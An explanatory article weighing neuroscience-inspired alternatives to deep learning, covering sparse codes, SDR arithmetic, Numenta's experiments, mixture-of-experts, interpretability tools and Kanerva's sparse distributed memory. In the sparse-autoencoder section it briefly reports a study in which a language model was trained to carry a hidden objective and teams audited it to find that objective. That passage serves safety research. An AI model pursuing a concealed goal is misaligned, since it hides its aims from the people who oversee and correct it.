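# Neuroscience-inspired alternatives to deep learning: sparse codes, concept spaces and memory systems, and the evidence for them

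## What brain-inspired proposals say deep learning lacks

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence, or NeuroAI, tries to build learning machines from mechanisms that neuroscientists and psychologists think operate in brains and minds. Its proponents are dissatisfied with deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, including the large language models (LLMs) that run chatbots. Deep learning began as a simplified picture of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued in 1943 that a neuron is a kind of logic device, either on or off, and that a network of them can calculate. Engineers have since moved away from using the brain as a model. NeuroAI researchers think they left out useful mechanisms, and that a machine with general intelligence, able to learn and reason across roughly the range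 of tasks a person can, will need some of them.

### How a deep network learns, and how it forgets

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The network's knowledge is stored in its weights, and an LLM has billions of them.

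Training usually begins with random weights. The network produces an output, the training program compares it with the right answer, and the difference is the error. The hard part is working out which weights to blame. Backpropagation is the method by which deep networks do this: it traces the output error back through all the layers to compute how each weight should change. For a connection from unit *i* to unit *j* in the layer above, the change is

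$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta \, a_i \, \delta_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\eta$ is a small step size and $\delta_j$ is the receiving unit's share of the blame. For an output unit, $\delta_j$ is the output error times the slope of the unit's curve. For a unit deeper inside, it is that slope times a weighted sum of the blame in the layer above, $\sum_k w_{jk}\delta_k$. So the correction to a weight near the input depends on every layer between it and the output.

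Local (Hebbian) learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes a connection using only the activity of the two units it joins. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, a_i \, a_j$$

so that units which are active together become more strongly connected. Apart from the sign, the two formulas differ only in the last factor. The activity $a_j$ is available on the spot. The blame $\delta_j$ has to arrive from elsewhere, and nobody has found wiring in the brain that would deliver it in the way backpropagation requires, which is why many neuroscientists consider the method biologically implausible. The weakness of the Hebbian rule is just as plain: it strengthens whatever occurs together, whether or not that helps with the task.

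*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes at length predictive coding, a theory of the cortex in which each level of the brain's hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and gets back the prediction error. Each level can then learn from its own error without waiting for one from the far end of the network. Under specific assumptions, the resulting weight changes converge to those of backpropagation, so a brain could perhaps get most of backpropagation's benefit through local learning.

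Whatever the learning rule, learning something new can damage what a network learned before. For example, a network might have two inputs and one output, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Task A requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, and backpropagation raises both weights to 0.5. Task B then requires an output of 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on B lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged because its input is 0. The network now gets B right but outputs 0.5 on A instead of 1. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and alternating between A and B in training would find them, but nothing in training on B alone favours them.

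Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. It also happens in large networks, where tasks share far more weights than in small ones. Critics of deep learning want continual learning instead, the ability to learn from a stream of changing tasks without losing the earlier ones. The usual fix is to mix old data in with the new or to retrain from scratch. Both work, but they require keeping the old data and training on it again.

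### The parts of the brain that matter here

Most of the proposals draw on a few brain structures. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a few millimetres thick in humans, with six layers of cells. It handles much of perception, planning and language. Its areas form a rough hierarchy. In vision, early areas respond to simple features and later ones to more abstract features. Rao and colleagues stress that an area that sends signals up to another also gets signals back from it. The wiring also looks surprisingly similar from one area to the next. This uniformity is the main support for the idea that the cortex is built from repeated small vertical units, called cortical columns. Researchers still dispute whether columns are functional units.

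The hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the temporal lobe, can store a single episode after one or a few exposures, whereas the neocortex learns slowly and picks up what many episodes have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent experience. Neuroscientists think this replay drives consolidation, the gradual transfer of new memories into stable long-term knowledge. The entorhinal cortex is the main gateway for signals passing between the neocortex and the hippocampus. It also contains grid cells, neurons that each fire at many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. These cells have inspired a good deal of work on maps.

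The artificial units in deep networks leave out most of what a neuron does. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that a neuron in the brain's cognitive areas has potential inputs from about 10,000 others, a branching shape that lets it process signals at many sites in parallel, and electrical properties that vary from cell to cell. An artificial unit has no spatial structure and only sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. Researchers don't yet know how much of the omitted detail matters for intelligence, and nearly all the proposals differ on this.

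### The argument for missing ingredients

The case against deep learning rests on several things that brains seem to do better. Brains learn from few examples, keep learning throughout life, build structured models of the world by acting in it, recall single episodes, and use very little energy. Proponents of brain-inspired designs argue that if deep networks do these things badly, they may lack the mechanisms that brains use to do them.

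The claims about what deep learning lacks are not equally well supported. One is that it needs far more examples than people do. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a child who learns to recognize dogs from a handful of cases with LLMs that need "effectively the entire internet". But the paper also describes the genome as the product of countless trials over evolutionary history, and a child has spent a long time looking at the world before anyone says "dog". Nobody has a good way to measure this head start, so the size of the gap is unknown.

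The strongest complaint is the lack of continual learning. Most deployed systems stop learning when training ends, whereas a physician, to use an example from Zador and colleagues, improves with every patient. Engineers compensate by letting a model look up documents, enlarging its context window (the text it can take in at once), or fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new material). Zador and colleagues call these workarounds because a looked-up document does not change what the model knows in the long run, the context window empties between sessions, and fine-tuning can degrade old knowledge. That description seems right, but it is less clear whether these limits matter to a user who gets the correct answer from a looked-up document.

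Memory for episodes is a related gap. A person who has never done any plumbing knows that they haven't, but Zador and colleagues argue that an LLM has no record of what it has and hasn't experienced to check its answers against. They think this is one reason it makes things up so fluently. Rao and colleagues add that a context window is a flat buffer, whereas the brain divides experience into episodes. They cite tests in which models did much worse when the relevant fact was in the middle of a long text.

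The argument about action goes furthest beyond its evidence. Rao and colleagues review recordings across the mouse cortex, which show that signals of an upcoming movement reach almost every area, including those that textbooks label sensory. Brains therefore do mix perception with action. Rao and colleagues go on to argue that an LLM which has never pressed an avocado has only a superficial grasp of "soft", but mouse recordings cannot show whether this is true. Specialists who met to discuss the question in 2025 disagreed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of their meeting, states that LLMs seem to have an internal model of the world despite training on text alone. The neurobiologist Michael Stryker flatly denies this in a personal statement in the same document.

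Another criticism of deep learning is its energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, which would power a brain for some 285,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since one trained model serves millions of people. More importantly, Zador and colleagues themselves attribute much of the waste to hardware, because conventional chips keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them uses far more energy than the arithmetic. A better chip could therefore close part of the gap without any change to the learning method.

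The AI systems that all these criticisms describe are still improving, and Zador, Fellous and colleagues softened some of their claims between drafts of *NeuroAI and Beyond*. The April 2026 draft listed AI's "inability" to interact with the physical world. The October version changed this to a "limited ability" and mentioned walking robots that cope with natural terrain and champion-level drone racing. It also said that most AI systems, rather than all of them, "cannot learn from experience after deployment", and it credited LLMs with solving open problems in mathematics, which the April draft did not mention.

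### Where the inference can fail

Even if the complaints are all correct, proponents of a brain-inspired method still have to show that a particular mechanism explains what brains do well, and that the same mechanism would help a machine. Behavioural experiments can establish that brains do something well. Which mechanism is responsible is a question for neuroscience, and often an unsettled one. For example, Rao and colleagues cite a growing body of evidence for predictive coding, including neurons in visual and auditory cortex that seem to signal prediction errors, while Zador and colleagues call it influential but say that the direct physiological evidence is still contested. Whether a mechanism would help a machine is an engineering question that can only be settled by building a working system.

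Brain-inspired designs may copy features that are only accidents of biology. Neurons send pulses over long distances partly because a smooth voltage would fade along a thin fibre full of salty water, a problem chips don't have. Evolution also builds on whatever is already there, as Rao and colleagues note when they explain why the nervous system is a hierarchy. They take this as a point in favour of hierarchy, but it could equally mean that some of the brain's layout reflects its evolutionary history and is of little use to an engineer.

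Another danger is that the brain's way is only one of several. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher who wrote a statement for the report by Fellous and colleagues, compares brains and AI to birds and airplanes, which must both contend with lift and friction. Richards means this as a reason for the two fields to talk, but it also suggests that AI need not copy the brain, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings. For example, any reasoner has to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, by the computer scientist Florin Leon (December 2025), describes four quite different models of how brain circuits might do this, using pointers, gates, partitions of a shared memory or the timing of oscillations. It also describes experiments showing that ordinary LLMs already do it, using vectors that they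 learned in training and that no one designed.

The brain offers so many candidates that it is easy to find support for a theory one already holds. In the report by Fellous and colleagues, Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories complains that people have long justified "toy ideas" of cognition by appealing to the "underconstrained complexity of the brain". He thinks new wiring diagrams and recordings will now let the field reject the bad ideas. The report also warns against copying brain structures for their own sake and calls for a concrete hypothesis about what each structure is for.

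Supporters also argue from history. Zador and colleagues say the major leaps in AI originated in neuroscience, citing McCulloch and Pitts's neuron, then vision networks modelled on the visual cortex, then the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture of today's LLMs. Their list omits backpropagation, which is used to train both the vision networks and transformers. The attention example is also doubtful. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as strikingly unlike the brain, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time, and as part of a wider move away from neuroscience as a source of ideas.

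### Replacing deep learning, or adding to it

People who agree that deep learning lacks something disagree about what to do. The widest search for ideas is Leon's 143-page *A Review of Findings from Neuroscience and Cognitive Psychology as Possible Inspiration* (2024), which ranges from single neurons through brain anatomy and theories of categorization to complete architectures of the mind. Leon argued then that deep learning fell short in abstract reasoning and causal understanding. By the 2025 survey, LLMs could reason in many steps, and Leon conceded that brain-inspired approaches to reasoning "seem to have lost their sense of urgency". Leon now looks to the brain for principles that might make transformers more efficient and modular, rather than for an alternative to them.

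Rao and colleagues also want to add parts, and they are more specific about which. Their design separates a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, from a policy, which chooses the action. The world model receives a copy of each chosen action, so the system can compare its prediction with what happened. Both have levels, and a high-level state or action ("drive to the store") sets up a whole smaller model or policy at the level below. This is the compositional structure they find missing, and it allows the same small pieces to be used in many tasks. The top level has an episodic memory that the system can read and write, perhaps keeping the most surprising episodes. In an offline "sleep" phase, the system would replay new combinations of these episodes as training data. An LLM could be part of this system or an outside partner that handles conversation. They did not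 test the whole system, but they support the proposal with results from smaller models of its parts.

The broadest statement comes from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, with about seventy researchers and program managers. It produced the long report by Fellous and colleagues and the shorter paper by Zador and colleagues. In the paper, Zador and colleagues call for memory systems that work at different speeds, signals modelled on dopamine and similar chemicals that control when and how much to learn, networks that begin with useful structure instead of random weights, sparse computation, and robots whose bodies and controllers develop together. Their near-term plans would add parts to existing systems, such as memory modules that researchers can test there. Some participants want to go further. In their statements for the report, Abhronil Sengupta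 calls for local learning in place of backpropagation, partly to save energy, and Christopher Kanan predicts that the first genuinely human-like AI will appear by the mid-2030s and will not be an LLM. The participants also listed weaknesses in their own field, including a lack of theory and too few "success stories", or too few visible ones.

Proposals to replace deep learning need different evidence from proposals to add a part to it. An added part has to improve the network it joins, which researchers can test by removing it. A replacement is much harder to justify, because it must first match deep learning at the many things deep learning does well. Engineers usually train added parts by backpropagation, and when they do, a part's success is little evidence about whether brain-like learning would work.

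### Four tests

A claim that some mechanism is a missing ingredient runs several questions together, and it helps to ask them one at a time:

1. Does the brain do it?
2. Does a model built on it work?
3. Does it beat a well-tuned conventional network on equal terms, because of the mechanism?
4. Does the gain last at scale?

The first is a matter for neuroscience and psychology. The second needs only a demonstration, which is possible for most published mechanisms. Proposals tend to run into trouble with the third. Equal terms means the same data, a similar amount of computation and equal effort spent tuning both systems. "Because of the mechanism" requires an ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Without one, a gain might come from extra memory, a helpful way of preparing the data, or some other difference between the systems.

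Convolutional networks, which detect the same small visual features all over an image, illustrate the tests. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to such features, so the idea does well on the first test, although a convolutional network also forces every copy of a detector to have identical weights, which no known brain process does. For years, these networks beat networks without that structure. Then transformers, which build in much less knowledge about images, caught up when they had enough training data. The fourth question is therefore difficult for any proposal whose main advantage is built-in knowledge, because more data can make up for the lack of it.

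Failing the first test does not make an idea useless. Backpropagation probably fails it.

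## Sparse codes: representing things with few active units

A sparse code represents each thing with a few active units out of many. It lies between two extremes. At one, each unit stands for a single thing, so a thousand units can represent only a thousand things. At the other, about half the units are active for anything the group represents. This allows far more patterns than anyone needs, but each unit takes part in so many of them that its activity alone means little. Ferrier (2014) explains in *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* that sparse codes appeal to people who want to do without backpropagation because a single layer of connections with local learning can associate many more pairs of sparse patterns than of dense ones.

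Sparse codes do well on the first test, which is whether the brain uses them. Ferrier reviews recordings of sparse activity in the hearing and touch areas of rats, in the insect smell system, and in the visual cortex of primates looking at natural scenes. Ferrier also cites an estimate that the brain's energy supply allows fewer than 2% of its neurons to be strongly active at any moment. This limit makes the recordings harder to interpret, because neurons might be quiet mainly to save energy and not because sparse codes are better for learning. In that case, a machine that copied the brain's sparse codes might save power but gain no other benefit.

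### Learning a sparse code from photographs

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness could explain how cells respond in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Many of these cells, called simple cells, respond best to an edge or bar at one place, at one angle and of roughly one width. Olshausen and Field treated a small patch of a photograph, $I(x,y)$, as a sum of features $\phi_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$. The features form a dictionary that all patches share, while the activities differ from patch to patch. A good code has a low value of

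$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the patch and the sum of its features. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. $S$ is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$, which makes the penalty smaller when activity is concentrated in one feature than when it is spread out. For example, with the logarithmic version and $\sigma = 1$, the activities (1, 0) have a penalty of 0.69, while (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length, has a penalty of 0.81.

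The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best activities for a patch. A feature's activity goes up if the feature matches the patch, and down if other active features already account for the same pixels. The penalty then pushes weak activities towards zero. Similar features therefore compete to describe the same part of the image. In the second step, after every 100 patches, the algorithm adjusts the dictionary:

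$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(I-\hat I)\big\rangle$$

Here $\hat I$ is the reconstructed patch, $\eta$ is again the step size and the angle brackets mean an average over patches. Each active feature shifts a little towards any part of the patch that the reconstruction missed.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random features on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the features had become small edges and bars at various positions, angles and scales, although the objective did not specify edges. They resembled the filters of V1 cells but were stubbier, on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gives features that spread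 across the whole patch and mostly don't resemble anything in the cortex.

Two goals, preserving the image and keeping activity sparse, are enough to produce filters much like those of V1, but this does not show that V1 is optimized for those goals. Olshausen and Field wrote that several other learning methods based on similar principles might give the same result. One of them, independent component analysis, which looks for outputs that are as statistically independent as possible, does give edge-like filters. Ordinary deep networks trained by backpropagation to name the objects in photographs, with no penalty on activity, also usually have many oriented edge detectors in their first layers. Natural images are full of edges, which are useful to almost any reasonable method that learns from such images. The filters are therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how the brain learns.

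The dictionary rule is also less brain-like than it looks. Like Hebbian learning, it multiplies a unit's activity by another quantity, but that quantity is the error that remains after all the active features are added together. Changing a connection would therefore require information about the activity of many other units, unless separate neurons carry the error, as they do in predictive coding. The model also leaves out much of what V1 does, such as responding to the direction of movement. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), a longer paper by Olshausen and Field, pays particular attention to dictionaries with more features than the image has dimensions. One patch then has many possible descriptions, and the penalty selects a sparse one.

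### The arithmetic of sparse patterns

The activities in Olshausen and Field's model can take any value, but a simpler kind of sparse code uses only ones and zeros. A sparse distributed representation (SDR) is a long binary vector with a small share of ones. The overlap between two SDRs, the number of positions where both have a one, measures their similarity. SDRs build on Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory of the 1980s and are the basic data format of Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded to build AI on a theory of the neocortex. In *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015), Ahmad and Hawkins worked out how reliably a system can recognize such vectors.

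Vectors of 2,048 bits with exactly 40 ones, about 2%, are typical of Numenta's systems. The number of such vectors is

$$\binom{2048}{40} \approx 2.37\times10^{84}$$

which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. If two of them are random, each one in the second vector has a chance of 40 in 2,048 of landing on a one in the first. The expected overlap is therefore 40 × 40 / 2,048, or about 0.8, and some 96% of random pairs share two ones or fewer.

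A system that compares vectors can declare a match when the overlap reaches a threshold $\theta$. To find how often a random vector would match by accident, one counts the vectors that share exactly $b$ ones with the stored vector. There are $\binom{40}{b}$ ways to choose the shared ones and $\binom{2008}{40-b}$ ways to place the rest among the 2,008 positions where the stored vector has zeros. Adding these up from the threshold to 40, and dividing by the total number of vectors, gives the false-match probability:

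$$P(\text{overlap}\ge\theta)=\frac{\sum_{b=\theta}^{40}\binom{40}{b}\binom{2008}{40-b}}{\binom{2048}{40}}$$

With a threshold of 20, the false-match probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. The system can recognize a stored pattern even after noise has moved half of its ones, with practically no risk of confusing it with a random pattern. With a threshold of 10, it tolerates losing three quarters of the ones, and the false-match probability is still only about one in 700 million.

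The system doesn't need to store the whole pattern. Ahmad and Hawkins find that if it stores only 20 of the 40 positions and requires 10 of them to be active, the chance of a false match is below one in 10¹². This could explain how a neuron recognizes a large pattern with few connections. A segment of a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, might connect to only a tenth of the cells active in a pattern. In an example from *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016), such a segment needs 12 active inputs to respond, and the chance that a random pattern sets it off is about one in 10¹².

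Several SDRs can also be combined into a union, which has a one wherever any of them does, so each stored pattern still matches it perfectly. The union fills up as patterns are added. After $M$ random patterns, the share of ones is about $1-(1-40/2048)^M$, which is 33% for 20 patterns. The probability that a new random pattern fits entirely inside this union is about 0.33⁴⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁹. Even if only 30 of its 40 ones have to fit, the chance is about one in 20 million. With 80 patterns, the union is 79% ones, and the chance that a new random pattern fits entirely rises to roughly one in 10,000. A system can use a union to hold several predictions at once when the next input is uncertain.

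These figures depend heavily on the length of the vectors as well as on sparseness. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, argue that false matches with dense vectors stay common however long the vectors are. But they set the threshold at half of a pattern's ones, which is about what a dense random vector shares with it by chance. A higher threshold solves most of the problem. Two random vectors of 2,048 bits with 1,024 ones each share about 512 ones, and hardly ever more than 550. If a match requires 600, the false-match probability is below one in 10¹⁴, and a pattern can still lose 40% of its ones and match. Dense codes are much worse at unions, since a union of five such patterns is 97% ones. They also take more computation to compare, because a program has to check about a thousand active positions instead of 40.

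The formula also assumes that the patterns are random, and real data are not. If a few bits are active for most inputs, accidental matches become far more common. More importantly, the formula applies only after something has turned images or words into SDRs so that similar inputs get overlapping SDRs. Finding a good representation is much of what deep networks do, and the formula doesn't help with that.

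### Sparse networks against ordinary ones

Ahmad and Scheinkman, both at Numenta, tested whether deep networks would gain the same resistance to noise. In each layer of a convolutional network, they kept the output of only the most active units and set the rest to zero. In the last hidden layer, they also connected each unit to only a random 30% of the units in the layer below. To keep the same few units from always being selected, they favored units that had not been selected recently. They otherwise trained the network with ordinary backpropagation.

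The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ahmad and Scheinkman trained the networks on clean images and tested them at eleven noise levels, from no noise to half the pixels turned nearly white. They also tested networks that mixed sparse and ordinary layers to find out which kind of sparsity was responsible for the results.

| Network | Correct on clean images | Correct across all noise levels |
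|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Sparse activity in every layer, sparse weights in the last hidden layer | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Sparse activity in every layer, ordinary weights | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Sparse activity except in the last hidden layer, ordinary weights | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Sparse activity except in the last hidden layer, sparse weights there | 98.9% | 64.2% |

The sparse network was about as accurate as ordinary networks on clean images and clearly more accurate on noisy ones. The networks in the last two rows differ only in the weights of one layer, and the one with sparse weights did worse. Sparse weights helped only when combined with sparse activity. On a second test, recognizing spoken digits, the sparse network gave 11,233 correct answers across the noise levels, compared with 8,730 for the best ordinary network.

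Independent results in *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (Bain, 2022) support this reading. Bain removed up to 97% of the weights from small networks without losing accuracy, but found no consistent gain in resistance to noise. So the benefit seems to come from sparse activity, and Ahmad and Scheinkman's ablations partly satisfy the third test. But their comparison slightly favored sparsity, because it did not include an ordinary network trained on images with added noise, which an engineer who expected noisy images would use.

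Numenta also used sparse activity against catastrophic forgetting, in networks with a simple model of dendrites. The output of each unit is

$$y = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)\times\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\max_j \mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}\big)$$

The first factor is the usual weighted sum of the inputs $\mathbf{x}$. In the second, each dendrite segment $j$ compares its weights $\mathbf{u}_j$ with a context vector $\mathbf{c}$ that identifies the current task, and the best match sets how far the unit is switched on. Different tasks should then use different units and interfere less. The network averaged 94.6% accuracy after learning 10 tasks in a row, each with the pixels of the digits scrambled differently, and 78.5% after 100 tasks. Bain reproduced both figures to within 0.3 percentage points. But when Bain replaced the context with zeros, so that the dendrites had no information about the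 task, most of the advantage over an ordinary network remained. The dendrite explanation was therefore mostly wrong, at least for this test. On a harder sequence of ten tasks with colour photographs, the ordinary, sparse and dendrite networks all did about equally well, even though Bain had tried many more settings for the sparse and dendrite versions.

All these networks learned by backpropagation. Abidalrekab and Hammerstrom (2026), in *Columnar-Embedder*, instead used a local learning rule to turn each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, into an SDR of 1,800 bits with 28 ones. A simple classifier then predicted each node's category from its code. On clean data, the SDRs did slightly worse than dense 64-number vectors from node2vec, a 2016 method. They did better once corruption reached about 10% on two citation networks and 20–30% on a network of products. However,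 SDRs have to be corrupted by flipping bits and dense vectors by adding random noise, so equal amounts of damage are hard to define. Abidalrekab and Hammerstrom don't claim that SDRs are better overall. The result is encouraging for local learning, but the largest graph had only about 34,000 nodes.

Sparsity should also reduce the computation needed to run a network. If one in ten weights and one in ten activities is nonzero, only about one multiplication in a hundred affects the result. Ahmad and Scheinkman found that their networks ran no faster than ordinary ones, because standard software still performed the multiplications by zero. Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, avoided this by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure. They arranged the weights so that several sparse filters had their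 nonzero entries in different places and could be overlaid to form one dense block. The chip multiplied only the weights that met an active input, and used a label on each weight to send the product to the right filter.

Hunter and colleagues' sparse network, which recognized single spoken words, had 127,696 nonzero weights, compared with 2.5 million in the dense version, and was about as accurate. One copy processed 102,564 words per second on the FPGA, 33.6 times as many as the dense network. The chip could hold 20 copies of the sparse network but only 4 of the dense one, which raised the advantage to 112 times. On an ordinary processor, the best software ran the sparse network only about three times as fast as the dense one. Part of the FPGA speedup may also come from the engineering, since the team designed a pipeline specifically for the sparse network and ran the dense one on the chip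 maker's general-purpose software. The saving is real, but it depends on unusual hardware, and results from a network that recognizes a handful of spoken words are weak evidence about large models.

### Sparsity in mainstream deep learning

Engineers have since made sparsity work at very large scale, in a form that looks much less like the brain. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a large block of the network is replaced by many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small router gives every expert a score, and only the few with the highest scores do any work. The layer's output is

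$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Many leading models now have this design, so it passes the fourth test. It gives a model room for more knowledge without a matching increase in computation. Because each expert is an ordinary dense block, it also suits graphics processors far better than scattered zeros do.

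Mixture-of-experts layers draw little on the study of sparse activity in the cortex. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in 1991 so that separate networks could specialize in different cases, and engineers revived it in the 2010s to make models larger without increasing the computation for each input. Routers tend to send everything to a few experts, so engineers add a correction that spreads the work, much as Ahmad and Scheinkman favoured units that had not won recently. But any competition among units runs into this problem, so the two corrections were probably developed independently.

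Sparse autoencoders have a much clearer link to Olshausen and Field. Researchers use them to interpret language models, whose individual units often respond to a confusing mixture of things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has units. A sparse autoencoder takes the layer's activity $\mathbf{h}$, turns it into a much longer vector of features $\mathbf{f}$ and reconstructs $\mathbf{h}$ from them. In its basic form it learns by minimizing

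$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

This is the 1996 objective, applied to a model's activity instead of a photograph. The main difference is that a single layer of weights computes the features in one step, whereas Olshausen and Field's algorithm searches for the best activities for each image patch.

Many of the features are easy to understand, but results on practical tasks have been mixed. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers applied directly to a model's activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. The team made this line of research a lower priority. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues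 (2025) also warn in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that explanations built in this way may partly reflect the chosen abstraction rather than the model itself. Sparse autoencoders examine a network after it has learned, so even if they help to interpret it, that would not show that a network learns better with a sparse code.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the extra layer of interpretation by making the model itself sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as many parts as possible without harming performance. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

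Some circuits are small enough to follow completely. For example, one model uses a circuit with nine connections to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit keeps track of nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones.

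Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. In a sample from one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, where the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity does seem to make individual weights easier to interpret, although most of the nonzero weights still have no simple explanation.

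The brain is sparsely connected too. Hunter and colleagues cite connection densities that are often below 5% for nearby cells in the cortex. But Gao and colleagues chose sparse weights because of superposition, and they don't claim that the brain works this way. The benefit also differs from the one that brain-inspired proposals promise. For a model of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones because they are so inefficient to train and run.

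## Associative memory and binding with very long vectors

An ordinary computer memory finds things by address, so a program has to know where a record is stored to get it back. People usually remember by content. A few notes bring back a whole tune, and a face in bad light brings back a name. Similarly, an associative memory takes a partial or damaged version of something it holds and returns the whole, or whatever it stored along with it. One family of proposals builds such memories from vectors with hundreds or thousands of components, and uses arithmetic on the same vectors to represent structured things such as a scene or a sentence.

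### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva published sparse distributed memory (SDM) in 1988 as a mathematical model of human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes it as a generalization of ordinary computer memory. Addresses and stored words are both long strings of bits, for example 1,000 bits each. No machine could have a slot for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the memory has far fewer slots, called hard locations. The standard example has a million, each with a fixed random address. "Sparse" refers to how thinly these locations are scattered among the possible addresses. The stored words themselves are dense, with about half of their bits set to one.

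The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ at each position with probability one half, so the distance averages 500, with a standard deviation of √1000/2, or about 16. Nearly all of the million locations are therefore between 420 and 580 bits away from any given address, and almost certainly none matches it exactly. So the memory uses every location within a chosen radius of the address. A radius of 451 is about three standard deviations below the mean and includes about 1,000 of the million locations. Jaeckel (1989) used an example of the same size to present an alternative design.

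Each location has 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a word, and they all start at zero. The memory works as follows:

- **Writing.** The memory finds all the locations within 451 bits of the address. In each of them, it adds 1 to the counter for every one in the word and subtracts 1 for every zero.
- **Reading.** The memory finds all the locations within 451 bits of the cue and adds up their counters, position by position. It outputs a one where the sum is positive and a zero elsewhere.
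- **Cleaning up.** If each word was its own address when the memory stored it, the output can become the next cue. Repeating this can turn a noisy cue into the original word.

Many words end up in the same counters, and reading works only if the right one outweighs the rest. Kanerva calculates this from the share of locations that an address activates, $p$, the number of locations, $M$, and the number of stored words, $T$:

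$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{pM}{\sqrt{pM\,[1+pT(1+p^2M)]}}$$

Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random words. Reading with the exact address of one word reaches all of the roughly 1,000 locations that contain a copy of it, so each bit gets 1,000 votes for the right value. Each of the other words shares about one location with it on average, which adds some 10,000 stray votes in total. These are wrong as often as they are right, so they mostly cancel, leaving a remainder with a standard deviation of about 145. The right value therefore wins by nearly seven standard deviations.

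A cue with 100 wrong bits reaches about 280 of the target's locations, which is enough to produce an output with only a few dozen errors. A second reading removes nearly all of them. A cue with 250 wrong bits reaches only about 60 locations, so the output is further from the target than the cue was, and repeated reading does not recover the target.

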